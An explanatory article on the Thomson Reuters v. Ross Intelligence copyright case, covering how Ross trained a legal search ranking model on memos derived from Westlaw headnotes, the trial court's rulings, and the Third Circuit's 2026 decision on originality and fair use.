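# Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence: Dale Cendali's copyright case over AI training data

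## Westlaw's headnotes and Ross's training data

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* is a US copyright case about training an AI system on another company's text without permission. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, one of the largest legal research services. In 2020 it sued Ross Intelligence, a startup that had trained a rival search tool on questions drawn from Westlaw's editorial notes. Dale Cendali, of the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, represents Thomson Reuters. On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled in Thomson Reuters's favor. It was the first US appeals court to decide whether AI training is fair use, a defense that excuses some copying of protected work. The dispute depends on how an editor writes a note of a sentence or two, and on what Ross's contractors did with thousands of those notes.

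### What Westlaw sells

Westlaw's subscribers pay to search court opinions, statutes, regulations, law journals and treatises. The case concerns the opinions. American judges follow earlier decisions, so a lawyer with a legal question has to find out how courts have already answered it, and there are millions of opinions to search.

No one owns the text of judicial opinions. Ross's appeal brief, *Redacted Page Proof Brief for Appellant* (Voigts, Acharya and colleagues, 2025), traces this rule to *Wheaton v. Peters* (1834), in which the Supreme Court held that no reporter of its decisions could have a copyright in its written opinions. The Court explained in *Banks v. Manchester* (1888) that judges' work sets out the law, which binds every citizen, so everyone must be free to publish it. A month later, in *Callaghan v. Myers*, it added that a publisher can hold copyright in the explanatory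 material it writes to accompany an opinion. In line with this distinction, Thomson Reuters's copyright registrations cover Westlaw's editorial content and disclaim anything that federal officials wrote as part of their duties.

The case centers on headnotes, each a short statement of one point of law in an opinion. Westlaw's attorney-editors write the headnotes, which appear above the text of the opinion. Judge Stephanos Bibas described how they work in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023), the first of the trial court's two main rulings. Clicking on a headnote takes the reader to the passage it came from. Each headnote also has a key number, which marks its place in Westlaw's index of legal topics, the Key Number System. Clicking on the key number brings up a list of other cases that make the same point, so a lawyer can use one relevant opinion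 to find others.

In the Third Circuit's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) summarized the detailed guidelines that editors follow when writing headnotes. A headnote should be no longer than 800 characters where possible. It should state the point of law, separate from the court's reasoning, and include only the facts necessary to that point. Editors generally follow the court's language, and they must provide enough context for someone who has not read the opinion to understand the headnote.

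Each side relied on a different part of those guidelines. Voigts and colleagues stressed the instruction to follow the court, and argued that Westlaw forbids its editors any independent thought. In *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees*, Thomson Reuters's lawyers, Means, Cendali and Simmons (2025), listed the decisions that editors still make: whether an opinion deserves any headnotes and how many, what to leave out, which passage to link, and which key number to assign. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an editor who copies a sentence word for word has still selected it from a long opinion. The parties disagree mainly about how much that selection matters legally.

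### Ross and the refused license

Ross began as a student project. In 2014 IBM invited the University of Toronto's computer science department to a competition in which teams used Watson, IBM's question-answering system, to solve a data problem in an industry of their choice. Andrew Arruda, Jimoh Ovbiagele and Pargles Dall'Oglio chose legal research, and their team came second. They wanted lawyers to be able to ask questions in ordinary English instead of using the usual Boolean search, which joins keywords with operators such as "and" and "or". The three founded Ross to develop the idea, and the company had entered the market by 2015. It later dropped Watson and built its own search engine.

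Ross bought a collection of about ten million judicial opinions. When a user typed a question, an open-source keyword search pulled passages from the collection, and a trained model then ranked them from best answer to worst. Unlike the keyword search, the model had to be trained to identify good answers to legal questions.

To train its AI, Ross needed more than the opinions themselves. It needed questions matched with passages that answered them, and Westlaw's millions of headnotes linked to passages were very close to that. Ross asked for a license, but Thomson Reuters, which does not allow customers to use Westlaw to develop a competing platform, refused.

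### How LegalEase made the bulk memos

Ross then hired LegalEase Solutions, a legal research contractor with its own access to Westlaw. LegalEase brought in a subcontractor, Morae Global, and together they produced about 25,000 training documents, known in the case as bulk memos. Each memo contained one legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, each graded on how well it answered the question.

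According to Voigts and colleagues, Ross paid $1,000,000 and received between 100,000 and 150,000 graded answers, roughly 50,000 pages of work. That comes to about $40 a memo. At that price, a drafter could not spend long reading an opinion and thinking up a question about it. A witness in the case called headnotes "an easy way" to frame a question.

The drafters worked through Westlaw's index. Means and colleagues reproduced pages from the contractors' instructions, in which supervisors divided the key numbers among employees and told them to prepare a memo for every unique headnote. One topic under forgery had 293 headnotes, which would mean 293 memos. For a time, LegalEase also used a bot to scrape text from Westlaw.

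Next, the drafter turned the headnote into a question. Most of the headnotes and questions in the case are under seal, but one example from the "Best Practices Guide for ROSS Intelligence" is public. It uses an opinion about the destruction of a mobile replica of a sixteenth-century Spanish galleon, built from a used school bus. One of Westlaw's headnotes for the opinion reads: "Under Nevada law, abandonment of property may be inferred from acts done." In the guide, the drafter makes this a question mostly by reordering the words: "May abandonment of property under Nevada Law be inferred from acts done."

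Bibas (2025) noted in his second main ruling, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, that the same guide also warned against simply pasting headnotes into the questions. Ross maintained that lawyers drafted the questions and that the headnotes only influenced them. The Nevada example suggests how small that difference could be, though one example from a manual cannot show what happened in 25,000 memos.

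The drafter then collected the answers, which were all quotations from judicial opinions and had to include at least one passage of each grade. The public part of the guide's example ends at the question, so the table completes the Nevada memo with fictional passages. Only the grades and their meanings come from the case.

| Grade | Meaning | Illustrative passage |
|---|---|---|
| Great | Answers the question completely | "In Nevada, a court may infer from an owner's conduct that the owner has abandoned the property." |
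| Good | Mostly answers it | "Leaving goods behind for years, with no attempt to recover them, can be evidence of abandonment." |
| Topical | Somewhat responsive | "The first person to take possession of abandoned property becomes its owner." |
| Irrelevant | Does not answer it | "A tenant must give thirty days' notice before ending a monthly lease." |

Montgomery-Reeves found in the record that the passage graded "great" was most often the one Westlaw's editors had linked to the headnote. In those memos, the contractors took from Westlaw both the wording of the question and the pairing of a legal point with its source. Voigts and colleagues presented the grading as the LegalEase lawyers' own contribution, the part that required legal judgment. That may be right for the lower grades.

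On appeal, Ross did not contest that LegalEase and Morae Global had copied headnotes, or that it was responsible for what they did, but it insisted that the quantity was tiny. In the Third Circuit's *Transcript from the audio recording of the oral argument* (2026), Ross's lawyer Mark Davies put the share at 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or about 22,000. The courts have so far ruled on 2,243 of them.

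LegalEase also sent Ross a list of 91 topics from the Key Number System and 500 opinions with Westlaw's annotations. Ross consulted the topics for an experiment in sorting questions by subject, which it abandoned. It said it did not use the opinions.

### From memo to search engine

A ranking model works on numbers, so Ross had to convert the memos into numbers. According to Voigts and colleagues, software first removed very common words such as "is", "to" and "of", then reduced the rest to their dictionary forms, so that "swam" and "swum" both became "swim". The Nevada question would become something like "abandonment property Nevada law infer act do".

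A program that Ross called the Featurizer then calculated 27 numbers, or features, for each question paired with each of its passages. These described the question, the passage and the relation between them. A count of shared keywords is a simple feature of this kind, but it cannot distinguish "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog". Ross's lawyers said that the more complex features captured such differences. The passage's grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, accompanied the 27 numbers.

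Ross used this data to train LambdaMART, an open-source ranking model that scores each passage by adding up the results of many small decision trees. In training, the model compares passages that belong to the same question and adjusts the trees so that better-graded passages score above worse ones. The memos therefore had to include bad answers for the great ones to be ranked against. Of the memos it kept, Ross used about 80% for the initial training and the other 20% to check the results.

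Davies told the judges that Ross had used deep-learning neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots, but LambdaMART is not a neural network. Ross's lawyers also mention neural language models in their brief. These were presumably used elsewhere in the system, perhaps to produce some of the features.

According to Ross, the trained model contained no text, only what it had learned about which passages suit which questions. But Ross had made many complete copies of the memos while developing it. Bibas listed them in 2023: the company kept the memos on its servers, copied them into its machine-learning system, sent a further copy to another server and made more on employees' computers. Copyright lawyers call this intermediate copying, meaning copying during development that leaves no copied material in what users receive.

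Ross's users typed a question and received a list of quotations from judicial opinions, ranked by relevance, with no commentary. They never saw a headnote, a key number or a bulk memo. The tool was not generative AI, which produces new text or images. Davies pointed out at the Third Circuit argument that a tool that only quotes opinions cannot invent one.

### The law in brief

Copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying facts and ideas. To qualify, a work must be original. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a case about telephone directory listings, the Supreme Court defined originality as independent creation plus at least a little creativity. The amount of labor is irrelevant, so a directory that took a year to compile may still fail the test.

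To prove infringement, an owner must show a valid copyright, actual copying, and substantial similarity between the copy and the protected parts of the work. The owner can prove actual copying with an admission, or with evidence that the defendant had access to the work and produced something similar enough to suggest copying. Someone who arrives at the same words independently has not infringed. Courts judge substantial similarity by asking whether an ordinary user would regard the two works as basically the same, and the ordinary user of a headnote is a lawyer. But a headnote and a memo question may resemble each other only because both draw on the same judicial opinion, which anyone may copy.

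Fair use, under section 107 of the Copyright Act, excuses copying that would otherwise infringe. The defendant has to prove it, and judges weigh four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative, which means that it has a further purpose or different character from that of the original.
2. The nature of the copied work. Creative works get more protection than factual ones.
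3. The amount taken, and how important that part is to the whole work.
4. The effect on the value of the work or on its market, including markets that the owner could be expected to enter later.

There is no formula for adding these up, but the first and fourth usually count for most.

Both of Bibas's main rulings came on motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide issues without a trial. The judge may grant the motion if no reasonable jury could find for the side opposing it, and must read the evidence in the light most favorable to that side. If there is a real dispute about a fact that could change the outcome, that issue goes to trial.

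## The lawsuit from 2020 to 2026 and Dale Cendali's part in it

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in the federal trial court in Delaware in May 2020. More than six years later, no jury has heard the case, although it was once a day away from trial. Judges have made every decision so far, based on written briefs and oral argument.

### Cendali and her colleagues

Dale Cendali heads the copyright, trademark, internet and advertising group at Kirkland & Ellis and teaches copyright and trademark litigation at Harvard Law School. Many of her best-known cases concern fair use, and she has usually represented the copyright owner.

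According to World IP Review's *Dale Cendali*, Cendali represented the novelist J.K. Rowling in the litigation over the Harry Potter Lexicon, a fan's encyclopedia of the Harry Potter books. After a trial in 2008, the judge ruled that the Lexicon copied too much of Rowling's wording to be fair use. In that case Cendali opposed a reference work based on novels her client owned. For Thomson Reuters she is defending headnotes, which are also a reference work based on other people's writing, in this case judicial opinions that no one owns.

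She also represented the Associated Press against the artist Shepard Fairey, who had based his "Hope" poster of Barack Obama on one of the agency's photographs and claimed fair use. The two sides settled in 2011, before any court had decided whether the poster was fair use, though Cendali counts the case as a win.

Of Cendali's other cases, the closest to this one may be Fox News's suit against TVEyes, a commercial service that let subscribers search recorded television and watch clips. She won it for Fox. She also represented Oracle during parts of its long software copyright case against Google, which Google won on fair use grounds in the Supreme Court in 2021. She has occasionally argued for fair use, as when she defended the video game company Take-Two over its depiction of athletes' tattoos.

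In a *Litigators of the Week* interview with Am Law Litigation Daily from the week of the 2025 ruling, Cendali said she thought Thomson Reuters had contacted the firm because of this record. Her colleagues Joshua Simmons and Miranda Means were also interviewed. Cendali and Simmons argued the summary judgment motions in court, and Means, a former student of Cendali's at Harvard, was the main author of the fair use brief. All three later signed Thomson Reuters's appeal brief.

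### The complaint and the closure of Ross

The complaint accused Ross of copyright infringement and of tortious interference with contract, that is, of wrongfully causing LegalEase to break the contract that gave it access to Westlaw. The interference claim does not depend on whether the headnotes are original, so Thomson Reuters could still win on it if the copyright claim failed.

Ross shut down in early 2021, less than a year after the complaint, saying the lawsuit had left it unable to raise new investment. It seems to have stopped operating without filing for bankruptcy, though it is sometimes called bankrupt. A bankruptcy filing normally halts lawsuits against a company automatically, but this lawsuit continued, with Ross still defending itself and pressing its own claims.

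Ross's antitrust counterclaims accused Thomson Reuters of tying, which means requiring customers who want one product to take another. Ross argued that lawyers who wanted Westlaw's collection of public law had to take its search tool as well, which left little room for a company selling only a search tool. Thomson Reuters won summary judgment on the counterclaims in the fall of 2024, so they never reached a jury. A separate group of Kirkland lawyers, Dan Laytin, Christa Cottrell and Cameron Ginder, handled that part of the case and earned their own 2024 *Litigators of the Week* feature in Am Law Litigation Daily for it.

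### From the 2023 ruling to the eve of trial

Judge Stephanos Bibas, who made all the main rulings in the trial court, is an appeals judge on the Third Circuit. That court hears appeals from the federal trial courts of Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Section 291(b) of the federal judicial code lets the chief judge of a circuit temporarily assign one of its appeals judges to a trial court in the same circuit, which lawyers call sitting by designation. The case first belonged to Leonard Stark, a Delaware trial judge who moved to a different appeals court in 2022. Oddly, the assignment meant that any appeal from Bibas's rulings would go to his own colleagues.

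Both sides moved for summary judgment on the copyright claims, and in September 2023 Bibas denied most of both motions. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that he treated the main issues as questions of fact for a jury, including whether the headnotes had copyright protection and whether Ross's copying was fair use.

The court set the trial for August 2024. Means recalled that the Kirkland lawyers were in Delaware, preparing to start the next day, when Bibas postponed it and asked both sides to brief summary judgment again. "I think we were as surprised as everyone else," she said. The new briefs covered infringement and fair use, which Bibas had declined to rule on the year before.

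Cendali attributed the delay to Bibas having decided the first motions without oral argument. She thought the pretrial conferences had helped clarify some of the issues. Bibas did hear argument on the later motions, and Simmons described a "eureka moment" during it, when it became clear that Ross had taken the editors' judgment about how to frame each headnote. These are one side's recollections, given just after a win, but they fit the order of events.

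### How Bibas changed his mind

On February 11, 2025, Bibas ruled that Ross had directly infringed 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use. He acknowledged that he had reversed himself. The ABA Journal quoted his remark that "a wise man knows when he is wrong" and his admission that wisdom had come late in this case.

Besides apologizing, Bibas gave a legal reason for taking fair use away from the jury. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes it. Fair use is a mixed question of law and fact. A jury decides disputes about what happened, what someone intended or what is likely to happen, and a judge decides how the law applies to the jury's findings. In 2023 Bibas had thought the parties disagreed about facts, especially about whether Ross's training was transformative. By 2025 he had concluded that they mostly disagreed about how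 to apply the law to facts that neither side seriously disputed.

Whether Ross meant to compete with Westlaw was a question of fact, which a jury could have decided if Ross had denied it, but Ross had advertised itself as a competitor. The remaining question was whether copying to build a competing search tool counts as a use with a "further purpose or different character". That is a question of law, because it depends on the legal meaning of those words, which no witness could settle.

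Bibas had never ruled in Ross's favor on fair use, so his reversal was less erratic than it first appears. He first ruled that a jury should decide the question, and later that no jury was needed. Still, he had considered largely the same dispute twice within seventeen months and reached different conclusions about whether a reasonable jury could side with Ross. That helped Ross argue that an appeals court should review the question before the case went further.

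Cendali said she would remember an "academic debate" with Bibas about the fair use factors and *Feist*, the Supreme Court's decision on originality. "He gave us all a lot of time," she added. The ruling came on her birthday. She called it a useful framework for other disputes over AI training, including those about generative AI, but acknowledged that each case has its own facts about purpose and market effect. Simmons was bolder, stating as a rule that copying original material to compete with its owner and replace it in the market is not fair use.

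### The appeal

A losing party in federal court normally cannot appeal until the whole case ends. Bibas had granted only partial summary judgment, and the remaining issues still had to go to trial. Section 1292(b) of the judicial code allows an earlier, interlocutory appeal if the trial judge certifies that the order involves a controlling question of law, that there is substantial ground for difference of opinion about it, and that an immediate appeal may end the case sooner. Even with that certification, the appeals court can refuse to hear the appeal.

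At the parties' request, Bibas certified two questions:

1. Are the headnotes and the Key Number System original as a matter of law?
2. Was Ross's alleged use of the headnotes fair use?

Ross filed its petition on April 14, 2025. Ross cited Bibas's change of mind and his acknowledgment that there were grounds for difference of opinion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges Review of Key AI Copyright Questions in Westlaw Case* (2025). The Third Circuit accepted the appeal in June, according to IPWatchdog's *Amici Back AI Company's Third Circuit Appeal of Summary Judgment* (2025).

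Ross's briefs attacked the originality of the headnotes but not that of the Key Number System, so Montgomery-Reeves treated that part of the first question as forfeited and did not decide it.

Many outsiders filed amicus briefs, which let people who are not parties to a case try to influence the result. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* lists ten for Ross and twelve for Thomson Reuters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Internet Archive, library associations and technology trade groups supported Ross. Disney and four other film companies, record labels and book publishers supported Thomson Reuters. So did Relx, which owns LexisNexis, Westlaw's main rival. Relx presumably had more to fear from a rule that left editorial notes open to copying than from a win for its competitor. Law professors filed on both sides.

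In March 2026, Ross also sent the appeals court a letter about Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department, arguing that the government's reliance on AI models made fair use in AI training "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). Ross later cited a Justice Department statement, and Thomson Reuters responded in September that the statement did not support Ross's fair use defense, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

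In April the court had asked the parties to explain, within fourteen days and in no more than seven pages each, how its new decision in *ASTM v. UpCodes*, another fair use case, affected the appeal.

Judges L. Felipe Restrepo, Tamika Montgomery-Reeves and Emil Bove heard oral argument in Philadelphia on June 11, 2026. They questioned both sides but pressed Ross harder. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Hammer Ross Over Westlaw Rivalry in AI Copyright Case* (2026), the panel immediately asked about the effect of Ross's copying on Westlaw's market. Law360's *3rd Circ. Asks How Legal Tech AI Tool Differed From Westlaw* noted that the judges repeatedly asked Ross's lawyer to explain how its product differed from Westlaw.

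If the headnotes had no copyright protection, Ross could not have infringed them and the judges would not have needed to consider fair use. *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) took the panel's focus on fair use as a sign that it might decide the AI training question instead of ruling only on whether the headnotes were protected.

On September 29, 2026, the panel affirmed Bibas's ruling, holding that the headnotes were original and that Ross's use of them was not fair. Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the opinion, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and resisted the idea that it was about the future of AI in law.

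### Rehearing and the Supreme Court

Ross said within days that it would go to the Supreme Court. But first, on October 7, it told the Third Circuit that it would seek rehearing en banc, in which all of the court's eligible active judges reconsider a panel's decision, and asked for three more weeks to prepare. Thomson Reuters did not object, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026), and the clerk moved the deadline to November 3.

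In its petition for review by the full court, Ross argued that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (quoted in Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). Courts of appeals seldom grant such petitions, because a majority of the active judges must vote to rehear the case. The Third Circuit refused on December 2, 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*). Yaira Dubin of Gibson Dunn, Ross's lawyer, said that the ruling exposed AI developers to severe liability and that the company would ask the Supreme Court to review it.

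Ross ordinarily has 90 days from the refusal to file that request, called a petition for a writ of certiorari, so its deadline is in early March 2027 unless it gets an extension. The justices accept only a small fraction of the cases offered to them. If they decline this one, the Third Circuit's answers to the certified questions will stand, and the case will go back to Delaware.

### What remains for trial

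Bibas decided only part of the case in 2025, and the appeal dealt with only part of his decision. Jenner & Block and the Kirkland lawyers between them identify these matters as still open:

- **Other headnotes.** Thomson Reuters accuses Ross of copying thousands more than the 2,243 in the ruling. A jury could find that some of these are not original, or that the drafters did not copy them.
- **Other Westlaw material.** This includes further editorial content and the Key Number System. Bibas found the Key Number System original, but did not decide whether Ross had infringed it.
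- **Indirect infringement.** Thomson Reuters also wants to hold Ross liable for what LegalEase did. Contributory infringement means knowingly causing or helping someone else to infringe, and vicarious infringement means profiting from infringement that one had the right and ability to control.
- **Tortious interference with contract.** Bibas left this claim for the jury in 2023, and the later rulings did not change that.
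- **Damages.** No court has yet decided what Ross owes, even for the 2,243 headnotes.

Ross conceded copying and responsibility for the contractors only for the appeal, so it may be able to dispute both points before a jury. The concessions therefore may not help Thomson Reuters much with the indirect claims. Bibas also left open whether the copyrights in some of the 2,243 headnotes had expired.

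Means said in 2025 that damages would be a key part of the trial. But Ross has had no business since early 2021, and it is unclear how much it could pay. A settlement would spare both sides the trial, though Ross presumably has little reason to agree to one while it still hopes the Supreme Court will hear the case.

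## The infringement claim: originality and copying

In this case, all three elements of infringement (a valid copyright, actual copying and substantial similarity) depended on comparing the judge's opinion, the headnote and the memo question. If a headnote repeats the opinion, there may be nothing in it to protect, and it is hard to tell whether the drafter of the memo question copied the headnote or the opinion.

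### Why Bibas changed his mind about originality

In 2023 Bibas thought that the more a headnote repeated the opinion, the less original it was and the weaker its copyright. The parties disagreed about how closely the headnotes followed the judges' words, so he left the question to a jury. He also left the originality of the Key Number System to a jury, because Ross alleged that a computer program made most of the sorting decisions and that the system's main topics were those of ordinary law school courses.

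Thomson Reuters did better on actual copying. Bibas ruled in its favor on that element in 2023 because LegalEase had admitted copying at least parts of headnotes directly, according to Means and colleagues. He also rejected Ross's argument that it had used too small a part of Westlaw to infringe, according to the case summary on Knowing Machines. Substantial similarity remained unresolved because it depended on how much protection copyright gave the headnotes.

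By 2025 Bibas had decided that overlap was the wrong test. Thomson Reuters had registered its copyright in Westlaw, so the copyright was presumed valid unless Ross could show that the material was unoriginal. But *Feist* requires only a small creative spark. Bibas found one in the headnotes as a group, because Westlaw's editors had selected and arranged them. He also found one in each individual headnote, and explained this by comparing the editor to a sculptor.

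The court reasoned that even a headnote copied word for word from an opinion is original, because an editor who picks one sentence out of a long opinion expresses an idea about what matters in it. It compared the editor to a sculptor, who makes a protected work by choosing what to cut from a block of marble that no one can copyright. The originality of the Key Number System was easier to show, because Thomson Reuters had chosen one of many logical ways to organize legal topics.

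Voigts and colleagues replied that the Third Circuit had already rejected a similar comparison. In *Southco v. Kanebridge* (2004), a manufacturer claimed copyright in its part numbers and compared the choices behind them to a photographer's. Then-Judge Samuel Alito wrote that the numbers followed mechanically from fixed rules, so the company had no creative choices to make. Means and colleagues answered that Westlaw's manuals show several acceptable ways to write a headnote for the same passage, which a system of fixed rules would not allow.

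They have the stronger argument there, but the sculpture comparison is still weak for verbatim headnotes. A sculptor can find many figures in a block of marble, while a quoted sentence is already in the opinion, so selecting it is more like cropping someone else's photograph. Patry Copyright Blog's *Westlaw and AI* (2025) likewise stressed that headnotes derive from uncopyrightable opinions, unlike the novels and artworks in other AI training cases. Voigts and colleagues gave the example of a line from a 1967 opinion, "summary judgment is a lethal weapon". It would be odd if Westlaw gained a copyright in those words by placing them above the opinion.

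Bibas's ruling on infringement did not need the comparison, however, because he granted Thomson Reuters nothing on verbatim headnotes.

### How Bibas arrived at 2,243 headnotes

Thomson Reuters accused Ross of copying 21,787 headnotes, but asked for summary judgment on only two batches of them. The larger batch had 5,367 headnotes. Bibas had ordered Ross to list every headnote it considered a verbatim or nearly verbatim quotation, and Ross left these off its list. Thomson Reuters took that as an admission that they were protectable. Bibas reasoned that Ross might have conceded that the headnotes differed from the opinions, but had not conceded that the memo questions copied the headnotes.

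The other batch came from Ross's own expert, Barbara Frederiksen-Cross, who compared the headnotes, questions and opinions. For 3,384 headnotes, she found that the question closely resembled the headnote and that the headnote differed significantly from the opinion. Both findings supported Thomson Reuters's claim. The parties disputed whether valid registrations still covered 554 of these headnotes, which left 2,830 without that dispute.

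Ross objected that Thomson Reuters had left 1,623 of the 2,830 headnotes off its list of those infringed. Bibas had accepted that objection in 2023 but now rejected it, because Thomson Reuters had filed its list the same day Ross filed the expert's report and so could not have studied her findings first.

Bibas treated the report as a concession of copying but still compared the texts one by one. He ruled for Thomson Reuters only where he thought no reasonable jury could disagree.

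| Headnotes | Number | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All those that Ross allegedly copied | 21,787 | Mostly left for trial |
| Missing from Ross's list of near-verbatim quotations | 5,367 | Left for trial |
| Identified by Ross's expert, with undisputed registrations | 2,830 | Compared one by one |
| Found to be infringed | 2,243 | Summary judgment, subject to any expired copyrights |

The 2,243 headnotes are about a tenth of those in dispute and about four-fifths of the batch he compared. The list is under seal, so outsiders cannot check his comparisons, but he invented an example based on a sentence in *Feist*, and the main differences in it show what he was looking for.

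| Opinion | Invented headnote | Invented memo question |
|---|---|---|
| "Original, as the term is used in copyright" | "Originality, for copyright purposes" | "originality for copyright purposes" |
| "(as opposed to copied from other works)" | Omitted | Omitted |
| "possesses at least some minimal degree of creativity" | "has some minimal degree of creativity" | "has some minimal degree of creativity" |

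A drafter working only from *Feist* would be unlikely to make all the same changes that Westlaw's editor made. Since LegalEase had access to Westlaw, the shared changes are strong evidence of copying.

An editor's changes to a court's wording can help show copying, but it is less obvious that they are original enough to protect. In *Feist*, the telephone company had planted fictitious listings to catch copyists, and four of them turned up in its rival's directory. The company still lost because its listings were not original. In Bibas's example, the editor shortened a sentence and replaced a few words, but most of the wording is still the Supreme Court's.

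Bibas dealt with this through substantial similarity. Ross argued that a headnote has so little protectable expression that only a virtually identical copy could infringe it, a test the Ninth Circuit applies to what it calls "thin" copyrights. Bibas did not adopt that test, but he accepted its premise that the less protectable expression a work contains, the closer the copy must be. As a lawyer and judge, he considered himself an ordinary user of headnotes and therefore able to judge the resemblance.

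This also explains the exclusion of verbatim headnotes. When the opinion and the headnote have the same words, the question matches both, so it is hard to prove that the drafter copied the headnote and not just the opinion. Copyright forbids copying from the owner's work but allows anyone to take the same words from a free source. Copying a sentence from a headnote could therefore infringe even though copying it from the opinion would not, a result Voigts and colleagues called "nonsensical."

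Bibas also rejected Ross's other defenses to infringement. Ross's infringement was not innocent, because Westlaw's headnotes carry a copyright notice. Its claim that Thomson Reuters had misused copyright to suppress competition failed along with its antitrust counterclaims. Headnotes were also not stock material, like the damsel in distress in a historical romance, because an opinion does not have to include them.

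### Ross's argument and Cendali's answers

On appeal, Ross did not contest the copying, so the Third Circuit had no need to review how Bibas had compared the texts. Ross instead argued that no headnote can have a copyright of its own. Its argument had four premises:

1. The law is free to everyone.
2. Headnotes restate the law, mostly in the judge's words.
3. Routine changes to those words add nothing that copyright protects.
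4. There are so few accurate ways to state a holding that protecting one would amount to protecting the law itself.

Cendali and her colleagues accepted that the law is free, but denied that this covers what private editors write about it. They relied on *Callaghan*, which upheld a reporter's copyright in material that included headnotes, and on *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), where the Supreme Court described *Callaghan* that way. Ross had cited the Georgia case for its statement that "no one can own the law". The Court in that case denied copyright to annotations in Georgia's official code because their author was, in effect, the legislature, whereas Westlaw's editors have no legislative role.

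The American National Standards Institute (2025) made the same distinction in a friend-of-the-court brief with six other standards organizations. Standards bodies have a stake in it because governments often write privately drafted standards into law.

*Callaghan* makes it hard to argue that headnotes can never be copyrighted. But it does not show that every headnote qualifies, and it was decided a century before *Feist* made clear that labor alone earns no protection.

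Ross's claim that headnotes "parrot" opinions fits some headnotes better than others. Means and colleagues answered that the claim did not fit the 2,243 headnotes, which Ross's own expert had found to differ from the opinions. They also accused Ross of changing its position. In the trial court, Ross had argued that the originality of the headnotes was a disputed question of fact, which is different from saying that none is original.

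Ross relied on *Matthew Bender v. West* (1998) to argue that routine edits add nothing original. The Second Circuit denied West copyright in the case captions, lawyers' names, later case history and citations it had added to opinions. The court reasoned that an editor of opinions aims above all to be faithful to them, so "the creative is the enemy of the true".

That sentence describes Ross's case well, but the decision did not concern headnotes, which the defendants had removed before copying. Means and colleagues added that Ross had no evidence of an industry convention dictating what a headnote must contain, only Westlaw's internal manuals. LexisNexis writes different headnotes for the same opinions, and one of Ross's experts admitted that the number and content of headnotes can vary.

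Ross based its merger defense on the shortage of accurate ways to word a point of law. Bibas had rejected the defense in a sentence, saying that there are many ways to express one. Voigts and colleagues complained that he gave no example, and argued that the proper test is whether practical alternatives exist, given the text's purpose and limits. Means and colleagues replied that an editor can add different context or leave out different concepts. They also noted that Ross had the opinions and could have written its own questions, but had behaved "like a student copying from another kid in class".

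Six legal research organizations supported Ross on originality in a brief written by a Stanford law clinic. Stanford Law School's *Juelsgaard Clinic Urges Court to Protect Innovation in Legal Search* (2025) describes individual headnotes as "by definition almost completely unoriginal". One of the six, the nonprofit Free Law Project (2025), warned that legal information could become more expensive and less available to those who need it most. That is a reason to worry about broad protection for headnotes, but it is not relevant to whether an editor made creative choices.

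### The Buick headnote

At oral argument, Judge Bove tested Ross's position against a headnote for *Seymour & Burford Buick Corp. v. Richardson*, a 1953 Virginia Supreme Court decision. According to Ritti and Whitford, he observed that the editor had left out citations and other parts of the opinion and had independently judged what to highlight. Davies answered that identifying or restating a legal proposition cannot create a copyright, because such a copyright would take part of the law out of the public domain.

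Means and colleagues reproduced a headnote from a Virginia opinion but did not name the case. The headnote fits Bove's description and may be the same one. It distinguishes a "cause of action", the wrong that gives someone grounds to sue, from a "right of action", the right to bring the suit. The corresponding passage in the opinion is a long discussion of older decisions, including one about a city's sixty-day deadline for reporting an injury.

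The headnote partly supports Ross. Its opening, on when a cause of action accrues, comes almost word for word from an 1888 decision the judge quoted. Dropping the citations was also routine. But the editor left out the dispute over the city's deadline and combined the definitions into one sentence that makes sense without the opinion. Those choices are modest, but another editor could easily have made different ones.

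Merger doesn't seem to apply either, because the distinction can be expressed in other words, such as "The wrong is the cause of action; the right of action is the power to sue over it." This version keeps the two unavoidable legal terms and changes nearly everything else. Davies's worry about the public domain is overstated here, since anyone may still explain the distinction or quote the Virginia court.

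Ross's argument is much stronger for a headnote like the Nevada one on abandoned property, from LegalEase's guide, than for the Virginia one. A writer could change "acts done" to "conduct" or make the sentence active, but there is little else to change.

### The Third Circuit's ruling and the dispute over merger

The panel rejected Ross's argument. Montgomery-Reeves held that the undisputed evidence showed a "creative spark" in Thomson Reuters's materials. Westlaw's guidelines support that, since giving a headnote enough context to stand alone requires an editor to decide what a reader needs to know.

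At the argument, Montgomery-Reeves pointed to headnotes that condensed long passages into short statements of principle and asked why that was not original enough. Bove said everyone agreed that the creativity was not remarkable, but the editors did more than copy. He found "discretion" even in an example that Ross called a "straight copy". If selection alone is enough for originality, that remark would also apply to the verbatim headnotes that Bibas left for trial.

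Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that had filed a brief supporting Ross, objected within days. In its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen wrote that the court had got the merger doctrine wrong, and a caption expressed the hope that "only three judges" would end up making that mistake.

There is a good case for that view. A headnote has to be short, accurate and worded in the terms that lawyers search for. An editor cannot replace "reasonable" with "sensible" for variety, because a court may read the two differently. The more closely a headnote meets these requirements, the fewer alternative wordings remain. Merger can apply even when there are a few ways to express an idea, so the general flexibility of language is not enough to rule it out.

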